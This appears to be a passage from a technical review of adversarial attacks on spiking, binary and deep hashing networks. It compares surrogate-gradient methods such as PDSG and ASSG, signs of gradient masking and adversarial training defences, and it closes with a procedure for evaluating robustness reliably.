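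Hao and colleagues found that as γ increased, the success rate rose to a single peak and then fell, as expected from the trade-off. The best γ was smaller for a network that kept half its potential at each step than for one without leakage. HART succeeded on 96.22% of pictures in the single-step test above. But the attacker has to search for γ again on each new network, and then uses the same value for all its neurons.

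### PDSG: setting the width from the potentials

Lun and colleagues' potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) replaces the search with a measurement. It starts from a finite difference, which estimates a slope by moving the input a noticeable distance in both directions and comparing the outputs. Let u be the potential, V the threshold and H the step function. For a random number z and a scale δ, the estimate is

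[ H(u + zδ − V) − H(u − zδ − V) ] · z / (2δ).

If the move zδ is too short to reach the threshold, the two outputs are equal and the estimate is zero. If it reaches the threshold, the estimate is |z|/(2δ). PDSG takes the average over z drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose density is φ(z). Only values of |z| above |u − V|/δ contribute. With both tails included, the average is

(1/δ) ∫ z φ(z) dz, from |u − V|/δ to infinity.

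Since zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z), the integral is simply φ at the lower limit. Setting δ to σ, the standard deviation of the potentials, gives

slope = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp( −(u − V)²/(2σ²) ).

The result is a bell curve centred on the threshold and as wide as the spread of the potentials. It is also the exact slope of a noisy neuron's average output when the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. If the noise is logistic instead, the average output has the tanh slope.

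The choice δ = σ depends on Lun and colleagues' assumption that an attack leaves the distribution of potentials about the same, because a large change in firing rates would show up in the device's power use. The moved potential u + zδ should then follow the same normal distribution as the original potentials, which makes z standard normal if δ = σ and u is close to the mean.

The weakest part of PDSG's argument concerns where to centre its bell-shaped surrogate. Neurons fire much less than half the time, so their mean membrane potential lies well below the threshold, but the surrogate matters most near the threshold. A bell centred at the threshold gives most of the gradient to the many neurons just below it and little to the few above, so PDSG moves the bell to the right by σ/2.

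For example, when V = 1 and σ = 0.4, potentials of 0.8 and 1.2 have the same slope, 0.88, without the shift. With the shift, the bell peaks at 1.2, and the slopes become 0.60 and 1.00. Fewer neurons are above the threshold, and the shift compensates by giving each of them more weight. The size of the shift was chosen by experiment. The success rate rose as the shift grew, then fell when it became too large.

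### One network, six surrogates

Lun and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 six times, each time with a different surrogate, and attacked every version with all six. The table gives success rates for one FGSM step at ε = 8/255. A rectangle of width w covers potentials within w of the threshold.

| Trained with | Rectangle, w = 1 | Rectangle, w = 2 | Rectangle, w = 0.5 | Arctangent | Triangle | PDSG |
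|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, w = 1 | 52.36% | 64.13% | 27.20% | 68.56% | 41.29% | 79.56% |
| Rectangle, w = 2 | 48.33% | 73.03% | 20.99% | 59.41% | 37.06% | 84.68% |
| Rectangle, w = 0.5 | 44.50% | 50.73% | 29.25% | 65.35% | 38.41% | 79.85% |
| Arctangent | 47.10% | 60.98% | 25.72% | 66.91% | 37.79% | 82.07% |
| Triangle | 44.90% | 55.69% | 26.34% | 68.09% | 36.31% | 79.77% |
| PDSG | 60.57% | 65.99% | 26.76% | 64.73% | 51.44% | 82.02% |

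The attacker's surrogate mattered much more than the one used in training. In the first row, halving the rectangle's width nearly halved the success rate, and doubling the width raised it. Reusing the training surrogate worked best only for the network trained with PDSG.

The arctangent did better than the triangle on every network, even though its slope falls to half its peak closer to the threshold (at a distance of 0.32, compared with 0.5), so width near the peak doesn't fully explain the results. The arctangent also has a long tail, with about 4% of its peak slope left at a distance of 1.5 from the threshold, where the triangle's slope is zero.

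These large differences come from a one-step attack. On the first network, PGD at the same ε succeeded on 99.81% of pictures with the training surrogate and 100% with PDSG. At ε = 2/255, where PGD did not succeed on nearly every picture, HART often beat PDSG:

| Network and attack | Training surrogate | HART | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, PGD, 2/255 | 41.07% | 48.12% | 39.20% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, PGD, 2/255 | 81.92% | 86.95% | 78.50% |
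| Transformer, ImageNet, PGD, 2/255 | 90.01% | 91.41% | 87.43% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, random spike input, PGD, 8/255 | 39.66% | 42.30% | 39.98% |

In the first three rows, PDSG also did worse than the training surrogate. It did even worse on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at ε = 2/255, where it succeeded on 10.68% of pictures, compared with 44.79% for the Square attack, which uses only the network's scores. Adversarial examples therefore existed for many pictures where the PDSG gradient did not lead to one.

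### ASSG: a separate sharpness for every neuron

PDSG uses one width for a whole channel of neurons. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), which gives each neuron its own sharpness at each time step for each picture and updates it during the attack.

ASSG starts with a measure of gradient vanishing. Let s(x) be a surrogate slope at distance x from the threshold, symmetric, highest at zero, and scaled so that its total area is 1. The measure is the area between −|x| and |x|,

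G(x) = ∫ s(t) dt, from −|x| to |x|.

If G is near 1, almost all of the surrogate's area lies closer to the threshold than the neuron is, so the neuron gets little gradient. For the true slope of a step, G is 1 everywhere except at the threshold. For a tanh slope scaled to area 1, G is tanh(α|x|), which also measures how closely the relaxed value matches the real bit. A tanh relaxation that closely matches the bit therefore gives the neuron little gradient.

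The theorem is that G is concave for x ≥ 0, meaning that its rate of increase never grows. This follows because moving outwards by a small distance increases the area by about twice the slope at that point times the distance moved, and the slope never increases further out.

Concavity matters because a neuron's potential changes during the attack. For any concave function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). If u is now the distance from the threshold, then

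average of G(αu) ≤ G(α · average of |u|),

where G on both sides is the measure for α = 1. To keep average vanishing below a limit A, it is enough to set

α = ω / (average of |u|), with ω = G⁻¹(A).

Suppose a neuron spends half the attack at a distance of 0.2 and half at 0.6, and A is 0.87. For tanh, ω is 1.33, so α = 1.33/0.4 = 3.33. G is 0.58 at the first distance and 0.96 at the second, and the average, 0.77, is within the limit.

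The attacker can't know the average in advance, so ASSG keeps a running estimate. At step k it computes

M ← 0.9 M + 0.1 |uₖ|
D ← 0.9 D + 0.1 | |uₖ| − M |
α = ω / (M + 1.5 D).

M tracks the typical distance from the threshold, and D tracks how much that distance varies. A neuron with an unsteady potential gets a flatter surrogate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues start every neuron at M = 1 and D = 0, and search for the best A between 0.82 and 0.90. These surrogates are sharper than the tanh surrogate with the α that maximises its slope, which gives a G of 0.65.

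The update has a simple consequence. Once a neuron's distance settles at |u|, M equals |u| and D fades to zero. Writing k for the surrogate with α = 1, the slope becomes

α k(α|u|) = ω k(ω) / |u|.

The shape and the limit A now affect only the constant factor in the slope. With every surrogate, doubling a neuron's distance from the threshold halves the slope. This suggests that the choice of shape should matter less under ASSG, and the experiments support this. The table gives success rates on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, first with the best single α for each shape and then with ASSG.

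| Shape | Best fixed α | ASSG |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 81.07% | 89.53% |
| Normal bell | 81.29% | 89.46% |
| Sigmoid | 81.89% | 89.30% |
| Arctangent | 84.04% | 88.44% |
| Rectangle | 77.90% | 86.82% |

The gap between the best and worst shapes shrinks from 6.1 points to 2.7. The network's training surrogate was also a triangle, so the triangle row separates two sources of improvement. The training surrogate scored 75.11%. Searching for a better fixed α added about 6 points, and adapting α to each neuron added another 8.5.

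### An attack for unreliable gradients

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged on these networks even after hundreds of steps with ASSG. They designed stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), which keeps two running averages for each pixel: m, of the normalised gradient, and v, of its normalised square. Each pixel then moves by

η · m / √v, clipped to between −η and η,

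and the attack returns any pixel outside the ε limit to its edge. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, so the pixel takes smaller steps. PGD with sign steps would move it by the full η each time. The clipping also matters, since a version without it did better than Auto-PGD in short runs but worse in long ones.

The next table covers four CIFAR-10 networks, each using a different form of adversarial training. The attacks ran for 100 steps at ε = 8/255, and the last column gives results for SA-PGD instead of Auto-PGD.

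| Training method | Training surrogate | HART | PDSG | ASSG | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AT) | 75.38% | 77.22% | 69.31% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| With weight regularisation (RAT) | 70.81% | 73.15% | 67.38% | 81.49% | 86.44% |
| With sparse gradients (AT+SR) | 60.82% | 65.77% | 56.20% | 73.76% | 77.00% |
| TRADES | 66.27% | 70.63% | 59.15% | 75.91% | 79.56% |

The first network classified 78.69% of unaltered pictures correctly. If the success rates count only those pictures, its accuracy under attack was about 19% with the training surrogate and 9% with ASSG and SA-PGD. SA-PGD, the better optimiser, helped only when the gradient was good enough. With the training surrogate, it slightly lowered the success rate on this network, from 75.38% to 75.11%.

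ASSG's lead was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the corresponding figures for standard adversarial training were 88.22% and 93.19%. Its lead was largest on networks of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn their own thresholds. On CIFAR-10, SA-PGD attacks succeeded on 78.62% of images with the training surrogate, 43.43% with HART and 98.56% with ASSG. HART's derivation assumes a particular kind of neuron, while ASSG requires only the distance from the threshold.

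HART stayed slightly ahead when the input was a random series of spikes, by 63.60% to 62.84% with SA-PGD on CIFAR-10. ASSG also takes more computation. It needed 15.4 seconds for 100 steps on 256 images, compared with 11.3 for the training surrogate, and its success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

PDSG did worse than the training surrogate on all four networks in the table, which contradicts Lun and colleagues' main results. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the short attacks in earlier papers, which may have favoured surrogates that raise the loss quickly at first. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Lun and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and PDSG succeeded on 71.92% of pictures while the training surrogate succeeded on 41.39%. Their adversarial training used a smaller ε (2/255 instead of 8/255), and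 the two papers used different network designs.

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) cites the ASSG results as evidence that measured robustness depends on the attack's numerical choices. Its own audits instead check every change in a defined set. A defence can further complicate the choice of surrogate by moving potentials out of the surrogate's range, as *MPD-SGR* (2025) does.

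### What carries over to a hash code?

A hashing model has one step function per bit, all in its last layer. The surrogate's sharpness also needs to match the model here, and the typical size of |z| is the guide for setting it. The surrogate or sharpness schedule used in training won't necessarily suit an attack, because it was chosen to help the weights learn.

ASSG's rule would also be easy to apply to a hash code, with |z| in place of the distance from the threshold. If each bit has α = ω/|z|, then tanh(αz) = A · sign(z), where A = tanh(ω), so every relaxed bit has the same size. For the inner-product loss, the relaxed loss is exactly A times the true loss. The program has to treat α as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the change in α cancels the change in z and the gradient is zero again.

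For pre-sign outputs of 0.2 and 3, this rule gives the first bit 15 times the slope of the second, compared with 97 times under an ordinary tanh with α = 1. The bit farther from zero therefore keeps more influence, but a bit very close to zero can get most of the total slope. In the 4-bit example, with outputs of 0.8, −0.3, 0.05 and 1.2, the third bit would get 79% of the total, compared with 36% under tanh at α = 1. Whether that helps depends on how many bits the attack can flip within ε, and no published hashing attack appears to have tested this.

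Other results depend on having many layers. In a spiking network, a poor slope distorts the gradient at every layer, which may be why changing the surrogate could move success rates by 50 points or more. A hashing attack applies the slope only once, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues found little difference between tanh and a method without it. The surrogate's height also matters more in a spiking ResNet, where some paths skip layers and cross fewer step functions. In a hashing model every path crosses exactly one, so a height shared by all outputs cancels out when the attack steps by the gradient's sign.

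PDSG's shift has less justification for hash codes, because it corrects for neurons that rarely fire, and a bit that is +1 for about half of all pictures has no such imbalance. SA-PGD is more promising because it needs only the pixel gradients and works with any surrogate. Adversarially trained hashing models are the natural place to test it, together with a separate α for each bit, since existing attacks already succeed on most undefended models.

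## How can one tell a robust model from a failed attack?

If a model keeps a high score under attack, either few adversarial images exist within ε or the attack missed them. Proving that none exist is possible only for small networks. For larger networks, evaluators look for evidence that the attack missed some.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a masked gradient. They had classifiers in mind, but each sign has a counterpart for hash codes.

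| Sign | Counterpart for a hash code |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | FGSM flips more bits than PGD at the same ε |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Pictures made on another model, or by a search that uses only scores, flip more bits than PGD |
| An attack with no limit on ε sometimes fails | t-MAP stays low even when every pixel may take any value |
| Random sampling finds adversarial pictures that the gradient attack missed | One of 100,000 random changes within ε flips bits that PGD could not |
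| A larger ε does not help | The Hamming distance to the target code stops changing as ε grows |

The third sign is easy to test. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the query with an image that has the target label, so t-MAP should be at least as high as the MAP that such images get as ordinary queries.

The second sign has already appeared in a spiking network, where the score-based Square attack did far better than PGD with the PDSG surrogate.

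Evaluators often add a sixth sign, that more iterations bring no gain. This sign is ambiguous because an attack also stops improving once it has reached the best possible result. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* offers a way to tell the difference. For an untargeted attack, the best possible output is the exact opposite of the code the attacker wants to get away from. Searching the database with that opposite code gives the MAP of a perfect attack on this target. The table compares this floor with the attack's actual scores on undefended NUS-WIDE models.

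| Iterations | MAP, 16 bits | MAP, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.70% | 78.11% |
| 1 | 62.82% | 63.77% |
| 10 | 13.18% | 13.44% |
| 100 | 11.96% | 11.93% |
| 1,000 | 11.76% | 11.88% |
| Floor | 11.69% | 11.75% |

The attack levels off within 0.3 points of the floor, so a better gradient could hardly improve it. More iterations also failed to strengthen Gupta and Ajanthan's attack on a binary-weight ResNet-18, but rescaling the network's final scores did strengthen it. On a defended hashing model, a score well above the floor may mean either that the defence works or that the attack is stuck.

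Another sign, specific to relaxed losses, is that the loss keeps falling but no real bit flips. To find out why, the evaluator can record |z| for the bits that still need to flip. If these values are shrinking, the attack is making progress and needs more steps. If they are not, the loss is falling only because the z values of already correct bits are moving further from zero, and the attack needs a mask, a margin or a different α.

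### Six indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned such advice into six measurements that a program can make during an attack. Most need some adjustment for binarised outputs.

| Failure | The indicator switches on if | With a hash code |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | the gradient is zero at every pixel, or computing it causes an error | one bit with a usable slope keeps it off, even if all the others have none |
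| Noisy loss | random changes of length 0.001 alter the loss by 10% or more on average | a loss on real bits rarely changes at all, and the percentage is undefined if the loss is 0 |
| Discarded success | the last picture fails but an earlier one succeeded | success has to refer to real bits |
| Unfinished attack | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | a relaxed loss can go on falling after the last bit has flipped |
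| Poor substitute | the picture fools the substitute model but not the real one | tanh at the output cannot cause this, but relaxed sign functions inside the network can |
| Failure without a limit | an attack with unlimited ε fails | t-MAP is the natural test |

The fifth indicator does not trigger for tanh at the output because tanh(αz) always has the same sign as z. If a relaxed value reaches the correct side of zero, the real bit has flipped too.

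The third failure is a programming mistake. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used attack libraries return the last image even if an earlier one was better. This mistake matters for hash codes because a step that lowers the relaxed loss can flip a bit back.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. One of these, defensive distillation, trains a classifier in a way that saturates its last layer. The original attack left it with 95% accuracy and triggered the first indicator. When they took the gradient from the final scores instead of the softmax, accuracy fell to 1%. Another defence compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no usable gradient. Attacking the classifier without the compression and transferring the resulting pictures to the full defence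 left 74% accuracy, and the fifth indicator was triggered for 78% of the pictures. BPDA, together with a better loss, reduced accuracy to 1%.

Every indicator also correctly stayed off for PGD against an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, and against an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. But Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation with every indicator off may still miss a stronger attack, since the indicators detect only known failures.

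### Random search and finite differences

An evaluator can also search for adversarial pictures without a surrogate. The simplest method is to try random changes within ε and count the bits that flip, but a rough calculation shows that this is weak. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose a pre-sign output responds equally strongly to all of them. PGD can move every value in the direction that helps the attack, so the effects add up. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, so the typical change in the output is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. The best of 100,000 random tries would achieve only about 1% of PGD's change.

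A random search that succeeds where PGD failed is therefore strong evidence of masking, but one that finds nothing is very weak evidence of robustness. Searches that build on their earlier successes, such as the Square attack, are a harder test, but they need a score that changes gradually. The Hamming distance changes only in jumps, so an evaluator with access to the model can give them h·z instead, which changes smoothly.

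An evaluator can also estimate slopes with finite differences, moving the picture a distance t in both directions. The choice of t is critical when the loss is computed from real bits. In the 4-bit example, the third output is 0.05 and has to become negative. Suppose moving along some direction lowers this output by 5 per unit and doesn't change the others. With t = 0.005, the output is 0.025 on one side and 0.075 on the other, so no bit flips and the estimated slope is zero. With t = 0.02, the outputs are −0.05 and 0.15, and the losses are −0.5 and 0. The estimated slope is then −0.5/0.04 = −12.5, which correctly indicates that this direction lowers the loss.

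Finite differences are too slow for a full attack, because estimating the gradient for every pixel value of a 224 × 224 picture would take about 301,000 runs of the network. They are more useful for testing the program. The evaluator picks a few random directions, measures how h·z changes along each, and compares the result with the gradient from backpropagation. An ordinary hashing model has no sign function between the pixels and z, so the two should agree closely. If they don't, the program has a bug or the network contains another step that blocks the gradient.

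### What exact answers showed on binary networks

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compares PGD's results with the exact answers of a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

Binary networks suit this method because each unit only counts how many statements about its inputs are true. For example, a unit might have three inputs that are 0 or 1, with weights +1, −1 and +1, and output 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1. The condition x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 is the same as x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2, so the unit outputs 1 if at least two of the statements x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 are true. Jia and Rinard wrote every unit in this form, rounded the pixel values to a fixed grid, and added the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. The solver then either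 finds an adversarial image within ε or proves that there is none. It works with whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

Several networks were trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, each with a different surrogate slope, and each was attacked with PGD using the slope from its own training. The perturbation bound was 8/255. The last column gives the share of images for which PGD found no adversarial version although one existed.

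| Surrogate slope | Unaltered | Under PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped (1 up to \|z\| = 1, then 0) | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 51% |
| tanh-shaped, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 41% |
| tanh-shaped, α chosen by attack | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 19% |
| Same, plus pictures from the solver | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 15% |

With the clipped slope, PGD made the network look twice as robust as it was. PGD also ranked two of the networks in the wrong order. The network trained with α = 1 scored slightly higher than the one with a chosen α, but its exact accuracy was more than five points lower.

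Jia and Rinard chose α by running PGD with different values at the start of each training epoch and keeping the one with the highest success rate. An evaluator can choose α the same way for a finished model. For the last row, they also trained on adversarial images that the solver found after PGD had repeatedly failed.

PGD misses some adversarial examples even when it has a true gradient, so the surrogate is not the only reason for its failures. Jia and Rinard give results for real-valued networks of the same design as their binary ones. At 8/255, the smaller real-valued network kept 26.78% accuracy under PGD, but an exact solver confirmed robustness on only 20.27% of the images and ran out of time on 2.47%. The binary version scored 24.60% and 18.93%, so the gap was about as large. At 2/255, the gap was wider for the binary network, at 7.6 points compared with 4.0.

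The solver took less than 0.2 seconds per picture, but only because Jia and Rinard had trained the networks to be easy to verify, with many weights set to zero and low counting thresholds. Without the low thresholds, one network took 206 seconds per picture on average. The networks are also small and classify fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The method would suit a fully binary hashing model, because "at least ten bits differ from h" is itself a counting condition. But most hashing models have real-valued layers before the sign function, which this solver cannot handle.

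### A classifier that outputs a code

Some defences use error-correcting output codes, in which each class has a codeword and the classifier picks the class whose codeword best matches the network's output. Verma and Swami proposed a well-known version in 2019. According to *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), it takes its codewords from Hadamard matrices and uses four networks, which together output 16, 32 or 64 bits.

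Any two rows of a Hadamard matrix differ in exactly half their positions, so two 16-bit codewords are 8 bits apart, and an output with three wrong bits is still closest to the right codeword. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the reasoning behind the defence: widely separated codewords should force the attacker to make larger changes, several networks should make fewer shared mistakes than one, and a sigmoid instead of softmax should leave more room for outputs that count as uncertain.

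But the distance between codewords is measured in bits, while the attacker's limit applies to pixels. If one small change to the picture pushes many outputs across zero together, that distance gives little protection. This is a danger when the networks are similar. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* criticises the design for this, since all four networks often learn to separate the full set of classes.

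The sigmoid also saturates, as tanh does, so an attacker does better to compute the loss from the values before it.

Verma and Swami tested their error-correcting code defence with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke it and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They kept PGD but changed its loss, which significantly reduced the defence's robustness, according to *Beware the Black-Box*. They therefore needed neither a new optimiser nor black-box access. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to defences, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

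Output codes may still have some value. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that classifiers that use them resisted adaptive attacks better when their networks were independent and their codewords well separated.

### Adversarial training for hashing models

The main defence for hashing models is adversarial training. It teaches a classifier to give an attacked picture its true label, but a hashing model outputs codes and has no such label to learn. The first method, ATRDH, attacked each picture towards a randomly chosen label and trained the model to keep the attacked and original pictures similar. Wang, Lin and Li object that a random target seldom produces the most damaging picture.

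Their method, CgAT, uses one code for both attack and defence. For each training picture, it computes a "center code", which is nearly the same as PgA's pharos code. It then repeats two steps:

1. Run seven PGD steps that push the picture's output away from the center code, with ε = 8/255.
2. Update the weights to pull the attacked picture's output back towards the center code, while also reducing the model's ordinary training loss.

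The center codes change during training because the model's codes do. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* presents a similar method, SAAT, which adds a small penalty on the distance between tanh outputs and real bits.

Both methods reduce the damage from attacks, but the measured benefit depends heavily on the attack used. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested PgA and earlier attacks on 16-bit models they had trained with ATRDH. The scores are MAP, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

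| Attack on ATRDH models | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.75% | 66.42% | 49.23% |
| ProS-GAN (targeted) | 73.33% | 67.07% | 49.59% |
| DHTA (targeted) | 49.97% | 49.16% | 32.16% |
| HAG | 41.99% | 42.15% | 26.50% |
| Lu and colleagues | 37.65% | 42.39% | 28.00% |
| PgA | 31.52% | 37.48% | 21.52% |

PgA cut the FLICKR-25K model's MAP by more than half, but anyone who tested the model only with ProS-GAN would have concluded that it was completely robust. Although MAP is not the right measure for a targeted attack such as ProS-GAN, the attack also did badly on t-MAP, the targeted measure. In the SAAT tests on 16-bit FLICKR-25K models, ATRDH reduced ProS-GAN's t-MAP from 73.06% to 49.76%, and DHTA's only from 82.98% to 73.45%.

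Defended models also need longer attacks. PgA levelled off after about 20 steps on undefended models and about 50 on ATRDH models. On the 32-bit FLICKR-25K model, MAP was 37.58% after 20 steps and 33.80% after 100.

### When the defence is stronger than the attack

The next table shows MAP for the 32-bit FLICKR-25K models that Wang, Lin and Li tested. Their own attack runs for 100 PGD steps and pushes the output away from the center code.

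| Attack | Undefended | ATRDH | CgAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.00% | 76.65% | 77.12% |
| HAG | 26.72% | 38.24% | 49.91% |
| Lu and colleagues | 19.34% | 39.18% | 53.42% |
| Wang, Lin and Li | 17.04% | 27.96% | 37.89% |

The attack by Lu and colleagues is almost as strong as the one by Wang, Lin and Li on the undefended model, but on the CgAT model it leaves MAP 15.5 points higher than the other attack does. An attack that does well on undefended models may therefore make a defended model look much more robust than it is.

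Under the strongest attack in these tests, CgAT's MAP is still higher than ATRDH's, by 9.9 points on FLICKR-25K, 23.5 points on NUS-WIDE and 11.6 points on MS-COCO.

One of the main results is less convincing. Wang, Lin and Li report that CgAT beats ATRDH by an average of 18.61 points on FLICKR-25K under the attack by Lu and colleagues. That average includes a gain of 30.77 points at 64 bits, where the attack left the CgAT model with a MAP of 69.91%. On the same model, HAG reduced MAP to 50.85% and DHTA, a targeted attack, reduced it to 54.58%. An attack designed to do untargeted damage has probably failed if a targeted attack does more of it. Under HAG, the gain at 64 bits was only 6.87 points.

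SAAT's results on FLICKR-25K also depend on code length. Its 16-bit model scored 30.55% under the attack from the same paper, slightly below ATRDH's 32.68%. At 64 bits SAAT scored 53.76% and ATRDH 33.32%, and this length accounts for most of the average gain of 6.66 points. Longer codes may be easier to defend, but a weaker gradient would produce the same pattern. On NUS-WIDE, SAAT is 11 to 13 points ahead at every length.

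The training loss in CgAT is smallest when every tanh output on an attacked picture equals −1 or +1, so it favours values of z far from zero, where tanh is flat. SAAT's penalty favours them too, though with a very small weight. This saturation could weaken an attack that goes through the model's own tanh, even if the model were no more robust. An evaluator can check for this by attacking the values before the tanh, with a flatter slope or a margin loss. If MAP hardly changes, saturation was not protecting the model.

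Training on a stronger attack does not guarantee a more robust model. Wang, Bai and colleagues trained NUS-WIDE models on images generated by PgA, then attacked them with PgA. MAP under attack was 26.72% at 16 bits and 37.70% at 32 bits, lower than ATRDH's 37.48% and 42.22%. At 64 bits it was higher than ATRDH's, 49.70% compared with 39.54%, but MAP on unaltered queries had dropped to 62.34%.

### Spiking networks that avoid the threshold

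Some recent defences for spiking networks, such as *MPD-SGR*, train the network to keep its neurons' potentials away from the firing threshold. A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in its input to gain or lose a spike, so small changes to the image should disturb fewer neurons.

The same training also removes the attacker's gradient. Suppose the threshold is 1, the surrogate is a triangle that reaches zero at a distance of 1, and training moves a neuron's potential from 0.5 to −0.2, so its distance from the threshold grows from 0.5 to 1.2. The neuron can still be flipped, though less easily, but its surrogate slope has dropped from half the maximum to zero. If an attack that reuses the training surrogate fails, it can't show whether the neuron was too hard to flip or the gradient was missing. An attack with a wider surrogate can, because its slope at 1.2 is not zero.

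The ASSG tests included a CIFAR-10 network whose adversarial training also made its gradients sparse. With the training surrogate, the attack success rate on this network was 14.6 percentage points lower than on the network with standard adversarial training. With ASSG and the improved optimiser, the gap shrank to 11.4 points. Masking therefore explains part of the gap, but most of it remained under the strongest attack in those tests.

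This result does not necessarily hold for defences that act on the potentials directly, because they may leave fewer potentials in the range where the surrogate gives a useful gradient. Evaluating these defences requires the same comparison, with surrogates fitted to the defended network's own potentials, plus a score-based attack that uses no surrogate.

### An evaluation procedure for binarised outputs

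1. Measure success on real bits. After every step, compute the real code and keep the picture with the best Hamming distance.
2. Find z. If the model ends in a tanh, take the values before it, and record the typical size of |z| and the number of bits whose slope rounds to zero.
3. Compare the gradient of h·z with finite differences in a few random directions. For a network with sign functions inside, this check works only on the layers after the last hidden one.
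4. Use a target code that takes unrelated pictures into account, and search with the ideal code to find the best score that any attack on it could reach.
5. Run PGD with several values of α, chosen to suit the typical |z|, and with a margin loss that needs no tanh. If the network is binary inside, vary the surrogate slope there as well, and for a classifier also the temperature scale.
6. Add steps and random starting points until the real Hamming distance stops improving. Use at least 100 steps on a defended model.
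7. Increase ε in stages up to the full pixel range. If the attack still fails there, fix it before reporting any score.
8. Run a score-based attack and transfer pictures from an undefended model. If either one beats PGD, the gradient is at fault.
9. If the network is small and fully binary, use an exact solver on a sample of pictures to measure how many PGD missed.
10. For each picture, keep the most damaging result from all the attacks, and report the final score together with α, the number of steps and the choice of target code.
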